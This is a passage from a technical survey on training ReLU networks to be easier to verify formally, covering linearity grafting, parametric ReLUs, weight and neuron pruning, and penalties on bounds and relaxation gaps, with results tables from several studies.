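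They then select the neurons with the highest values of γ·r_u − r_s. The weight γ falls from 2 to 0 during selection. To choose 20% of the neurons, they pick four batches of 5%, with γ equal to 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. The early choices therefore depend mostly on instability, and the last batch contains the least significant neurons that remain.

Each selected ReLU becomes a·z + b, with its own trainable slope a and intercept b. Training then continues for 100 epochs and updates all the weights, with a learning rate ten times higher for the slopes and intercepts. On one CIFAR-10 network, most learned slopes were between 0.1 and 0.3.

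The verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran on the first 1,000 test images with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The mean times exclude images that the network misclassified or for which an attack found an adversarial example. The perturbation radius was 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | ReLUs replaced | Unstable neurons | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
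| MNIST, 7 layers | none | 31.3% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 0.1% | 262 |
| | 30% | 10.4% | 99.1% | 95.2% | 59.4% | 137 |
| | 50% | 5.9% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 82.3% | 40 |
| | 80% | 4.0% | 98.6% | 92.7% | 82.4% | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | none | 15.9% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 37.4% | 128 |
| | 30% | 7.2% | 77.1% | 60.9% | 49.0% | 65 |
| | 50% | 5.4% | 74.1% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 39 |
| | 80% | 1.9% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 44.4% | 15 |
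| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | none | 17.8% | 84.9% | 68.1% | 1.3% | 122 |
| | 30% | 10.3% | 72.0% | 55.0% | 27.3% | 160 |
| | 50% | 4.3% | 62.2% | 47.7% | 39.1% | 43 |
| | 80% | 1.9% | 55.2% | 44.3% | 41.0% | 11 |

On MNIST, replacing half the ReLUs made verification more than six times faster and turned an almost unverifiable network into one with 82.3% verified accuracy. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the apparent slowdown from replacing 30% of the ReLUs is an artefact, because the bounds on the original network were so loose that the verifier stopped early on some images without verifying them.

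Verified accuracy depends heavily on which ReLUs are replaced. It was only 12.0% when Chen and colleagues replaced a random half of the ReLUs in the MNIST network. The learned lines matter less. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, replacing the same share of ReLUs with zero gave 48.4% verified accuracy, compared with 50.4% for learned lines and 37.4% for the original network. Removing the nonlinearity therefore accounts for 11 of the 13 points gained, and the learned lines add the other two, a difference of 20 images.

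The MNIST result is less impressive next to older work. Xiao and colleagues also trained a seven-layer network with RS loss at this radius, and it reached 95.60% verified accuracy and 98.95% test accuracy on a comparable sample. But their MILP verifier took 157 seconds per image just to build the problem, so grafting with α,β-CROWN was probably faster.

On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network, grafting beat a certified training method from 2020 by 2.9 points of verified accuracy and 16 points of test accuracy, and training took 1.1 hours instead of 16.3. However, the recent certified method that Han and Kim measured at the same radius has about 8 points more verified accuracy and 3 points less test accuracy than the grafted network, although on a different architecture. At 8/255, replacing 80% of the ReLUs gave only 14.9% verified accuracy.

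### Parametric ReLUs

A parametric ReLU is a compromise between keeping the ReLU and replacing it with a line. It outputs z when z is positive and αz when z is negative. Training sets the slope α (*Deep Learning Activation Functions*, 2024). A slope of 0 gives the plain ReLU, and a small fixed slope such as 0.01 gives the "leaky" ReLU.

The effect on the relaxation is easiest to see after rewriting the function as

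h = αz + (1 − α)·max(z, 0).

The first term is linear, so a verifier can represent it exactly. Only the second term needs a relaxation. For a slope between 0 and 1, the largest vertical error is therefore

(1 − α)·(−l·u)/(u − l).

| Slope α | Largest error for bounds [−1, 1] | Output range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 0.5 | [0, 1] |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | [−0.5, 1] |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | [−0.9, 1] |
| 1 (linear) | 0 | [−1, 1] |

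The neuron stays unstable at every slope except 1, so it still needs its 0/1 variable. A parametric ReLU therefore reduces the relaxation gap but not the worst-case number of branches.

The output range also grows with the slope, which is bad for interval arithmetic. For example, giving both neurons in the earlier sum ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) a slope of 0.5 turns the sum into |t|/2. For t between −1 and 1, the true range is [0, 0.5], but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 2]. Symbolic interval propagation can give much tighter bounds because the linear terms, t/2 and −t/2, cancel.

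Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio (2023) also used symbolic interval propagation to verify their networks in *Verification-friendly Networks*. Their training procedure adds a penalty that pushes the parametric ReLUs towards a smaller relaxation error, as they explain in an interview with their research group, SAIL Group's *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on verification-friendly networks* (2023). They report a tenfold reduction in verification overhead and 30 to 100% fewer timeouts than with plain ReLUs, with no loss of accuracy. Combined with adversarial training, the method improved certified robustness by up to 36% over adversarially trained ReLU networks. The gains may be smaller with a verifier that relies on interval arithmetic, for the reason above. In the same interview, they left the relation to certified training for future work.

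### Expressive power and verifier support

Linear neurons make a network less expressive. The accuracy figures suggest that a network can spare some of its ReLUs, but that the loss in accuracy grows quickly as more are replaced. On the four-layer CIFAR-10 network of Chen and colleagues, replacing the first 30% of the ReLUs lowered test accuracy by 2.9 points and raised verified accuracy by 11.6. Replacing the next 20% lowered test accuracy by another 3.0 points and raised verified accuracy by only 1.4. Increasing the share replaced from 50% to 80% lowered test accuracy by 12.9 points and verified accuracy by 6.0.

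Accuracy fell even more on larger CIFAR-10 networks. One with 17.2 million parameters was too large for the verifier's 48 GB of GPU memory, even with 30% of its ReLUs replaced. With half replaced, it could be verified and reached 28.3% verified accuracy, but test accuracy dropped from 90.7% to 62.6%. Accuracy under attack also fell, from 73.6% to 49.4%, so the network became less robust to attack even though it was easier to verify. On MNIST, by contrast, ReLU pruning barely reduced accuracy, and grafting half the neurons lowered test accuracy by 0.6 points.

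Parametric activations should reduce accuracy less, since each neuron stays nonlinear. Henriksen and colleagues reported unchanged accuracy, which is consistent with this. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) found that another activation function with trainable parameters gave lower clean and verified errors than ReLU in almost all settings. However, those networks had certified training, so the result is only weak evidence about the runtime of a complete verifier.

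Another objection is that verifiers must support the new functions. Chen and colleagues had to extend α,β-CROWN to handle layers that mix ReLUs with linear neurons. But a verifier that accepts only ReLUs can process a grafted network after a small rewrite. For any constant M of at least −l,

a·z + b = a·ReLU(z + M) − a·M + b,

and this ReLU is always on, so it adds no branching. The same trick can carry the linear term of a parametric ReLU alongside its ordinary ReLU.

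Some verifiers now handle leaky ReLUs directly. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), the verifier Marabou solved all 100 robustness queries on a leaky ReLU network for MNIST with five layers of 100 neurons, in an average of 67 seconds each. Speed still depends on how the verifier computes bounds. With a more computationally intensive method, Marabou solved only 40 of the 100 queries, in an average of 5,003 seconds each.

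## Weight sparsity and weight pruning

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the neurons in place. As described earlier, this makes the verifier's linear programs smaller, so they take less time to solve. It also narrows the neurons' bounds, which can shrink the search.

### One weight removed

Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0.5, 1]. The table gives the bounds of two neurons before and after the weight on x₂ becomes zero.

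| Pre-activation | Bounds before | Bounds after |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − 0.3x₂ − 0.3 | [−0.1, 0.55], unstable | [0.2, 0.7], stable |
| −x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.9 | [0.05, 0.7], stable | [−0.1, 0.4], unstable |

The width is half the sum of the absolute weights, so it falls from 0.65 to 0.5 in both rows. The first neuron becomes stable because its interval extended below zero only when x₂ was included. The second becomes unstable because x₂ always added at least 0.15, and without it the lower end of the interval falls below zero. Pruning therefore always narrows the interval but does not always stabilise the neuron. Adding the midpoint of the deleted term's range to the bias avoids the problem in the second row, because the new interval then lies inside the old one.

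The narrowing carries over to later layers. Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, prove that setting any weights to zero never widens an interval bound anywhere in the network. The proof combines the earlier formula for interval width with the fact that a ReLU cannot widen an interval. It assumes the other weights stay the same, but most pruning methods retrain the network afterwards, which can widen the bounds again. In their experiments, the average width still fell steadily as they pruned more, even after retraining. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where pruning alone can only improve certified robustness, but later gradient updates can enlarge the weights.

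### Separating the two effects

Xiao and colleagues added their sparsity steps one at a time to an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1. They first used ℓ1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training loss. They then set every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero.

| Training | Unstable neurons (mean) | Solve time (mean, s) | Build time (mean, s) | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy |
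|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 2,970.43 | 650.93 | 99.17% | 19.00% |
| + ℓ1 regularisation | 505.3 | 21.99 | 79.13 | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| + small-weight pruning | 502.7 | 11.71 | 19.30 | 98.99% | 89.13% |

The second step left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged but cut build time by three quarters and solve time by almost half, so nearly all of the speedup must come from smaller linear programs rather than from fewer unstable neurons. Gradient descent with an ℓ1 penalty leaves many weights close to zero but seldom exactly zero, and a weight of 0.0005 adds a term to the linear program just as a weight of 0.5 does. Deleting the smaller weight removes its term but hardly changes the bounds.

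Most of the fall in solve time came from images that the verifier could now finish within its 120-second limit. The share of images that timed out fell from 13.81% to 5.80%, which accounts for 9.6 of the 10.3 seconds saved per image.

The ℓ1 step changed both the bounds and the size of the programs. It removed two thirds of the unstable neurons and cut build time by a factor of eight. The solve times in the first two rows are not directly comparable, because the network without regularisation had a limit of one hour per image and Xiao and colleagues ran the verifier on only its first 100 images, 77 of which timed out. With the 120-second limit, the mean would have been between 92 and 120 seconds, which is four to five times the ℓ1 network's mean instead of 135 times. Without any limit, the ratio could be larger than 135.

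The two steps together added 18 errors on 10,000 test images, while accuracy under a gradient attack rose from 95.04% to 95.38%. Xiao and colleagues chose the largest ℓ1 coefficient they judged harmless to test accuracy, 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10. Few methods in this field help verification this much with so little loss of accuracy. The ℓ1 penalty alone removed about 1,000 unstable neurons per image, and ReLU pruning and RS loss together later removed about 400 more.

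### Why adversarial training favours sparse weights

The network in the first row already had somewhat sparse weights, because training against bounded changes to each input coordinate acts like an ℓ1 penalty. The effect is exact for a linear classifier. Let the label t be +1 or −1 and let the classifier be correct when t(w·x + b) is positive. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε does the most damage by moving every coordinate by the full amount in the harmful direction. This lowers the margin by ε|wⱼ| for each coordinate j, so the worst-case margin is

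t(w·x + b) − ε·Σⱼ|wⱼ|.

Each unit of absolute weight therefore reduces the margin by ε on every image. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a pixel has an average brightness of 0.6 in one class and 0.5 in the other, with both classes equally common. A unit of weight on this pixel adds 0.05 to the average margin but lets the attacker remove 0.1, so the best weight for the pixel, taken on its own, is zero.

The result depends on the limit on the attacker. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, the attacker could remove ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights. A tiny weight adds almost nothing to that sum, so training would do little to push it to exactly zero.

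No such formula exists for deep networks, but Xiao and colleagues observed that adversarially trained networks often have many sparse layers. The first row of their table shows that this sparsity was far from enough. One reason may be that the attacker's term is inside the classification loss, so images that the network already classifies correctly by a wide margin do little to shrink the weights, whereas an ℓ1 penalty pushes weights toward zero with the same strength throughout training.

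### Weight pruning compared with neuron pruning

Weight pruning gave much smaller gains in a study without adversarial training. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) compared it with neuron pruning on fully connected networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both the small and the larger network have three hidden layers, with totals of 112 and 224 hidden neurons respectively.

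For weight pruning, they deleted the smallest weights and then retrained the network. Their neuron pruning uses batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's values and multiplies them by a learned scale. They trained the network with an ℓ1 penalty that pushes these scales towards zero, deleted the neurons with the smallest scales, and retrained the rest. They also tested networks that were trained with this penalty but kept all their neurons.

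They gave three complete verifiers ten minutes per query at ε = 0.1. Marabou had 19 queries per network, while MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and ERAN, which combines approximate bounds with a MILP solver, had 20 each. Without pruning, no verifier solved more than one query on any network. The table shows the strongest pruning setting, which removed 90% of the weights or 75 to 80% of the neurons.

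| Network | Method | Test accuracy | Marabou | MIPVerify | ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | weight pruning | 98.2% | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| | neuron pruning | 95.1% | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| | scale penalty only | 96.1% | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| MNIST, larger | weight pruning | 98.5% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| | neuron pruning | 96.3% | 18 | 14 | 19 |
| | scale penalty only | 96.3% | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small | weight pruning | 88.7% | 2 | 5 | 19 |
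| | neuron pruning | 85.4% | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| | scale penalty only | 85.5% | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger | weight pruning | 89.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | neuron pruning | 87.1% | 0 | 17 | 20 |
| | scale penalty only | 85.6% | 0 | 19 | 20 |

Neuron pruning helped far more than weight pruning. It left the small network with 9,624 weights and 27 hidden neurons, while weight pruning left 5,290 weights and 112 hidden neurons. The number of neurons therefore mattered more here than the number of weights. Guidotti and colleagues similarly explain that deleting weights removes arithmetic but leaves most of the variables and constraints in place.

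The comparison somewhat favors neuron pruning, which lowered accuracy by two to four percentage points, while weight pruning left it almost unchanged. With milder pruning, the accuracies were closer. On the small MNIST network, removing half the neurons gave 97.5% test accuracy, and the three verifiers solved 5, 15 and 17 queries. Removing 70% of the weights gave 98.3%, and the verifiers solved 0, 0 and 7. On the larger network, the verifiers solved almost no queries after milder pruning with either method.

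MIPVerify and ERAN did about as well on the networks with only the scale penalty as on those with neurons deleted. The penalty had already made many neurons inactive, and the verifiers could remove them without a separate pruning step. MIPVerify's programs for these networks had less than a quarter as many 0/1 variables as its programs for the weight-pruned networks.

Marabou's zeros on those networks have a different cause. It stopped immediately and reported that no counterexample existed, while MIPVerify sometimes returned an invalid number. Guidotti and colleagues counted these queries as unsolved. They attribute both errors to numerical instability caused by very sparse matrices, and MIPVerify's developers confirmed this for their tool. Marabou's error is dangerous in practice because a user could mistake the result for a proof of robustness.

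### How much pruning narrows the bounds

A simple calculation may explain why moderate weight pruning did so little. Deleting the smallest weights removes many terms but only a small part of the absolute sum. If the weights entering a neuron follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the sum shrinks as follows:

| Weights deleted | Nonzero weights left | Absolute sum left |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
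| 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% |

At the first level, the linear program loses half its terms, but a first-layer neuron's bounds narrow by only a fifth. An ℓ1 penalty also shrinks the large weights, which may be why it stabilised so many neurons in Xiao and colleagues' experiment.

At high sparsity, weight pruning can also remove neurons. A neuron with no remaining incoming weights has a constant output, which the next layer's biases can absorb. Lastruccio and colleagues measured how often this happens in networks that replace a physical model in a larger optimisation problem. These optimisation problems use the same big-M encoding as a MILP verifier, but cover the whole input domain instead of a small region around one input.

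Deleting 80% of the weights reduced the number of 0/1 variables by 13 to 32%, depending on the architecture, and deleting 95% reduced it by 38 to 68%. Chance cannot explain these reductions. The deepest network has 102 neurons in each hidden layer, and if 80% of the weights were deleted at random, a neuron with 102 inputs would lose all of them about once in eight billion cases. The smallest weights must therefore cluster in particular neurons, so repeated weight pruning also removes some whole neurons.

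The largest networks, with about 200,000 parameters, mostly exceeded the two-hour limit before pruning. Deleting 99% of the weights made them solvable, as did deleting only 80% of the neurons, or 60% with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's incoming weights towards zero together. Across all the networks, pruning made solving 10 to 10,000 times faster.

These speedups probably do not carry over to robustness verification. The main test function has only two inputs, and far more neurons are likely to be unstable over its whole domain than around a single image. The study also reports approximation error instead of classification accuracy. It does support separating the effects, because both the linear-programming solver's time per step and the relaxation gap decreased with sparsity on the larger networks.

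Pruning can also help to find counterexamples for a network that its owner cannot retrain. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (Pham, Ren and colleagues, 2025) runs a MILP solver on a pruned copy and tests each input the solver finds on the original network. An input that the original also misclassifies is a counterexample, but a failed search proves nothing about the original, because the copy computes a different function. The best results came from deleting the smallest individual weights, often without retraining the copy. Retraining makes the copy more accurate but probably moves it further from the original.

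### Choosing zeros by linear programming

Pruning by size ignores what a weight does in the network. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, instead choose the weights of a trained network by solving an optimisation problem for each layer. (VNN stands for verification-friendly neural network.) The problem is to minimise the number of nonzero weights and biases in the layer, subject to two conditions on every image in a validation set:

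- No neuron in the layer changes its output by more than a tolerance τ.
- The network still predicts the correct class, if desired by at least a set margin.

Minimising the number of nonzero weights is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. It also requires every neuron in the current layer and later layers to keep its original on/off state on each validation image. Fixing these states makes each ReLU linear, so the problem becomes a linear program. The method solves it for the first layer, fixes the new weights, and moves on to the next layer.

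Even with τ = 0, many first-layer weights can be zero. Each neuron then has one condition per validation image: its output must stay exactly the same if it was on, and it must stay off if it was off. On MNIST there are 200 validation images, while a first-layer neuron has 784 weights and a bias. A linear program of this form always has an optimal solution with no more nonzero values than conditions, so at least 585 of the 785 values can be zero. Neurons in later layers have at most 200 inputs, so the same argument guarantees almost no zeros there.

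The conditions hold for only 200 images, and the network's output on any other image may change. The "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's title concern the class and margin on the validation images, not a region around each image. Proving robustness over a region still requires a verifier.

### Results for VNN

Most of the evidence comes from incomplete verifiers. The table shows the share of 200 test images that ERAN verified in its incomplete mode at a radius of 0.03, with τ = 0. The weight counts follow from the layer sizes.

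| Hidden layers × neurons | Weights | Verified, original | Verified, VNN | Time to produce the VNN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 22.5% | 75.5% | 40 |
| 2 × 100 | 89,000 | 3.5% | 70.0% | 101 |
| 5 × 100 | 119,000 | 0.5% | 38.0% | 147 |
| 8 × 100 | 149,000 | 0.5% | 28.0% | 195 |
| 5 × 200 | 319,000 | 0.0% | 4.5% | 463 |
| 8 × 200 | 439,000 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 618 |

Baninajjar and colleagues report up to 76 times as many verified images. This maximum comes from the 5 × 100 network, which went from one verified image to 76. The 2 × 100 network gained far more images, but ended with only 20 times as many as it started with. Accuracy on MNIST stayed in the same range. Networks pruned by weight size had similar accuracy but many fewer verified images. In a separate set of 7 × 200 networks, pruning between 10% and 90% of the weights by size did not make verification easier, which agrees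 with the weak results of Guidotti and colleagues.

They used a complete verifier, Marabou, only on the smallest network. Each of the 200 images gave nine queries, one per wrong class, with a limit of 600 seconds.

| Marabou's answer | Original network | VNN |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 1,237 |
| Counterexample found | 805 | 275 |
| Timeout | 954 | 288 |

Timeouts fell by a factor of 3.3, but the VNN was also more robust than the original network. In 269 queries, Marabou found a counterexample for the original and proved the VNN robust. Another 261 queries became harder, with Marabou finding a counterexample for the original but timing out on the VNN. This is good evidence that the method helps a complete verifier on a network with 100 hidden neurons. On the larger networks, more than 75% of the queries timed out.

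Baninajjar and colleagues tested the method on the two medical datasets with small convolutional networks, again using incomplete verifiers. For CHB-MIT, which contains recordings of brain activity from people with epilepsy, they trained a separate seizure detector for each of 23 patients. The VNNs had up to 24 times as much verified robustness, but average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%. Pruning by size kept 84.1% accuracy but produced fewer zeros. Pruning by size to the same sparsity as the VNNs reduced accuracy to 68.4%, so it mattered which weights were set to zero. For MIT-BIH, which contains heart recordings, they trained networks for 14 patients to detect irregular heartbeats. The VNNs had up to 34 times as much verified robustness, and average accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.0%.

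### Does VNN scale?

The linear programs may grow too fast for larger networks. The program for one layer needs conditions for every validation image and for every neuron in that layer and later layers. For the first layer of the 8 × 200 network, the conditions on the layer's own neurons contain up to 31 million terms.

The measured times are less discouraging. Producing a VNN on a laptop took about 0.9 to 1.5 seconds per thousand weights, and the time per thousand weights rose only slightly with network size. As a rough extrapolation, a network with 1.9 million parameters, like the large MNIST network of Liu and colleagues, would take about 48 minutes at 1.5 seconds per thousand. This would have to be done only once per network.

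The number of images is a bigger problem, because a larger network has more weights to choose and so needs more validation images to preserve its behaviour on other inputs. Each added image enlarges every linear program. On a 9 × 200 network with 200 validation images, raising the tolerance from 10% to 30% of each neuron's value lowered accuracy from above 90% to 80%. Baninajjar and colleagues found that more validation images improved accuracy, but they did not test CIFAR-10 or networks with millions of weights. The objection is therefore plausible for larger networks but weak at the sizes they tested, where the complete verifier reached its limit before the pruning method did.

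### Pruning with a GPU verifier

Li and colleagues tested pruning with β-CROWN, a complete GPU verifier and a predecessor of α,β-CROWN. They used a seven-layer convolutional network, the largest the verifier could handle on a 24 GB card, and verified 200 images per dataset with a 300-second limit per image. Each round of their main method removes the smallest 20% of the remaining convolutional weights, resets the others to their initial values, and trains the network again. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the convolutional weights remain.

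They also combined this pruning with their variant of RS loss, called NRS loss. For a neuron whose batch normalisation has the scale γ, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

Dividing by γ² removes the effect of this scale on the bounds, which addresses the original loss's dependence on a neuron's scale. The penalty is highest for unstable neurons with a small γ, but their gradient can be weak because the penalty curve flattens near its maximum of 1. For bounds of [−1, 1], a scale of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.995, and the gradient on the rescaled bounds is about 50 times weaker than at a scale of 1.

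The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 2/255. "Channel pruning" removes whole channels with small scales, so the share left is the share of channels in those rows and of convolutional weights in the others.

| Training | Pruning | Share left | Test accuracy | Verified accuracy | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | none | 100% | 82.4% | 1.5% | 278.9 |
| | weights | 3% | 62.2% | 23.5% | 135.3 |
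| | weights, with NRS loss | 3% | 60.7% | 25.0% | 131.2 |
| | channels | 35% | 56.9% | 26.0% | 72.9 |
| Certified | none | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 6.68 |
| | weights | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% | 6.65 |
| | weights, with NRS loss | 21% | 62.2% | 51.2% | 6.06 |
| | channels | 79% | 59.2% | 47.5% | 5.65 |

With adversarial training, pruning raised the share of images verified from almost none to about a quarter, but it lowered test accuracy by 20 points or more. Chen and colleagues got about 16 points more verified accuracy with linearity grafting, at the same test accuracy as the weight-pruned network. The comparison is loose because the images and architectures differ, but grafting looks like the better trade-off. Pruning lowered test accuracy less on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where weight pruning raised verified accuracy from 2.0% to 31.0% and lowered test accuracy from 94.8%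 to 92.3%.

The gains with certified training look better because both accuracies rose, but the comparison favours the pruned networks. Li and colleagues verified the network from every pruning round and reported the round with the highest verified accuracy on the same 200 images. The unpruned baseline was also weak, with verified accuracy about 15 points below what Han and Kim later measured for certified training on a different network. On CIFAR-10, NRS loss raised verified accuracy by only about one point over ordinary weight pruning, or roughly two images.

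With certified training, scattered zeros barely changed the mean time. Deleting 87% of the convolutional weights reduced it from 6.68 to 6.65 seconds. Another pruning rule, which deletes the weights that affect the loss least, left only 4% of them, and the mean time was 6.67 seconds. GPU verifiers normally store each weight matrix in full and multiply every entry, so a zero takes as much time and memory as any other number. But a MILP solver stores only the nonzero terms, which is why deleting small weights helped Xiao and colleagues so much.

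Weight pruning can still speed up a GPU verifier if it reduces the number of splits. This probably explains why time halved on the adversarially trained network, where the share of unstable neurons generally fell as sparsity rose. Certified training had already made the bounds tight, so little search remained for pruning to remove. Fixed overhead may also hide a small gain in such short runs, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a second channel-pruning method that kept 55% of the channels cut the time to 3.71 seconds.

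Removing whole channels makes the stored matrices smaller, so it saves time even with dense arithmetic. In tests with the verifier's faster incomplete mode, removing about 30% of the channels roughly halved verification time for networks with certified training and cut it by 60 to 80% for those with adversarial training. At high sparsity, channel removal also greatly reduced memory use, which allows the same graphics card to verify a larger network.

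## Penalising a loose linear relaxation

The methods so far stabilise neurons or remove weights, and tighten the linear relaxation mostly as a side effect. Tsay trains networks with penalties directly on the bounds and the relaxation gap. His networks are surrogate models, which solvers use for optimisation rather than robustness verification.

### Networks inside optimisation problems

A surrogate model is a trained network that stands in for a function too slow to compute, such as a simulation of a chemical reactor. An engineer samples the function, trains a network on the samples, and puts the network into a MILP with the usual big-M encoding. The solver searches for the input with the best predicted output. Grimstad and Andersson (2019) found in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs* that small ReLU networks suit this purpose and that tighter bounds can reduce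 solution times considerably.

*Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) distinguishes optimisation from verification. A verifier can stop once a bound shows that the margin is positive, but an optimiser has to find the best input and prove that no other input is better by more than a small tolerance. Even a tiny relaxation gap can therefore keep the optimiser searching.

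A surrogate problem also covers the whole input domain, where almost every neuron can switch. In most of Tsay's ordinary networks, all the hidden neurons are unstable, whereas in Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, about 11% are unstable around an average image.

A single domain makes training simpler because one set of interval bounds per training step covers every sample, whereas robustness training needs separate bounds for each image.

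The encoding is the same in both cases, so the link between bounds, relaxation and search should carry over to verification. The size of the speedups and the best penalty weights will probably be different, since these networks have at most 250 hidden neurons and between 2 and 75 inputs.

### Bound width and distance to stability

The bound-width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons. Write Δᵢ for the vector of these widths in layer i, and Δ′ᵢ for the widths after the ReLU. For a whole layer, the earlier formula for interval width becomes

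Δᵢ = |Wᵢ|·Δ′ᵢ₋₁, with Δ′ᵢ ≤ Δᵢ,

where |Wᵢ| holds the absolute values of the weights. Widths therefore multiply from layer to layer. If every neuron is always on, halving all the weights in five layers narrows the fifth layer's intervals by a factor of 32, while an ℓ1 penalty on the same weights only halves. The bound-width penalty thus takes account of where a weight sits in the network, which ℓ1 does not.

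The penalty also favours switching neurons off. A neuron with bounds [−1, 1] passes an interval of width 1 to the next layer. Lowering its bias by 1 changes the bounds to [−2, 0] and reduces that width to 0, while raising it by 1 changes them to [0, 2] and increases the width to 2. Gradient descent therefore lowers the biases of unstable neurons in every hidden layer except the last. This may be one reason why the penalty stabilises so many neurons without testing the signs of their bounds.

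The second penalty is the average distance to stability,

min(max(−l, 0), max(u, 0)).

This is the distance that Bias Shaping uses to rank neurons, and it is zero for a stable neuron. For an unstable neuron, the gradient of this distance with respect to the nearer bound always has magnitude 1, so unlike the gradient of RS loss, it doesn't shrink when the bounds are wide.

### The relaxation gap at a training point

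For a fixed input x, the network has one output, f(x), but the linear relaxation allows a range of outputs because its constraints use bounds for the whole domain. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives an example with a single ReLU neuron, where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs are in [0, 1]. At x = (1, 0), z is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs zero. The relaxation allows any output from 0 to 0.25, even though the bounds on z, [−1.5, 0.5], are exact.

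Let V(x) be the smallest network output that the relaxation allows at x. The relaxation-gap penalty is the average of

f(x) − V(x)

over some of the training points in each mini-batch. Tsay found that one point per mini-batch can be enough. If the surrogate problem maximises the output, the penalty uses the largest allowed output instead.

Training needs the gradient of V, which is the optimum of a linear program. Along with the optimum, a solver returns a dual variable for each constraint, which gives the rate at which the optimum changes when the constant in that constraint changes. For neuron j, the constraint is

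zⱼ − Σₖ wⱼₖhₖ = bⱼ,

so its dual variable νⱼ is the derivative of V with respect to the bias bⱼ. A small increase d in the weight wⱼₖ has the same effect as raising the bias by d·hₖ, where hₖ is the value in the relaxed solution. The derivative with respect to wⱼₖ is therefore νⱼhₖ. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient of f(x), so training solves one linear program per point and needs no further system of equations. The formula assumes that the linear program has a unique, non-degenerate solution.

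### Why the gap penalty needs the bound-width penalty

This gradient treats l and u as constants, although they change with the weights. Ignoring this change can reverse the direction of the update. For example, a network might output −ReLU(wx), with x in [−1, 1] and w = 1. At x = 0.2, the true output is −0.2. The relaxation allows the ReLU to be as large as (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, so V is −0.6 and the gap is 0.4.

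With the bounds fixed at ±1, the dual variable is −0.5. Increasing w changes V at a rate of −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 and the true output at a rate of −0.2, so the gap appears to shrink at a rate of 0.1, and gradient descent would make w larger. But the real bounds are ±w, which widen as w grows, and the gap is 0.4w, so reducing it requires a smaller w.

The bound-width penalty adds the missing part of the gradient. Here the width is 2w, so its derivative is 2, and adding a quarter of that to the gap's gradient gives the correct value, −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4. In a real network, the correct proportion differs between neurons and between inputs. Tsay uses one proportion for all of them, which avoids a more complicated calculation but makes the combined gradient an approximation.

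The gap penalty also limits what the network can represent. For fixed bounds, V is a convex function of x, because it is the optimum of a linear program with x among its constants. A network with no gap anywhere would have to be convex too, so it could not fit a function with several separate minima. This may be why strong gap penalties reduce accuracy so much in the results below. The limit would matter less in robustness verification, where the network would only have to be nearly convex within each small region.

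### Results on benchmark functions

Tsay trained surrogates for three standard test functions with two inputs: Himmelblau, which has four equally good minima, and Peaks and Ackley, which are harder. The networks have two, three or five hidden layers of 25 neurons and were trained for 200 epochs on 100,000 or 150,000 samples. The commercial solver Gurobi then had 1,800 seconds to find each network's minimum.

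The table shows the networks with five hidden layers on Ackley, the hardest of the three functions. λ is the penalty's coefficient. Test error is relative to training without a penalty and averaged over all three functions.

| Penalty | λ | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Nodes explored | Time (s) | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 125.0 | 777.9 | over 2.5 million | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
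| ℓ1 | 0.0001 | 123.3 | 89.0 | 1,752,605 | 1,304 | 32.9 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0001 | 118.5 | 107.0 | 3,377,901 | 1,721 | 12.1 |
| RS loss | 0.001 | 122.1 | 759.8 | over 2.6 million | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| distance to stability | 0.0001 | 101.2 | 12.7 | 357,570 | 492 | 0.80 |
| | 0.001 | 83.3 | 3.5 | 33,285 | 36 | 1.34 |
| bound width | 0.0001 | 99.3 | 8.5 | 486,829 | 470 | 0.78 |
| | 0.001 | 66.5 | 1.8 | 3,712 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
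| gap | 0.0001 | 125.0 | 0.02 | 601,896 | 592 | 0.90 |
| | 0.001 | 125.0 | 0.00 | 59,792 | 74 | 2.17 |
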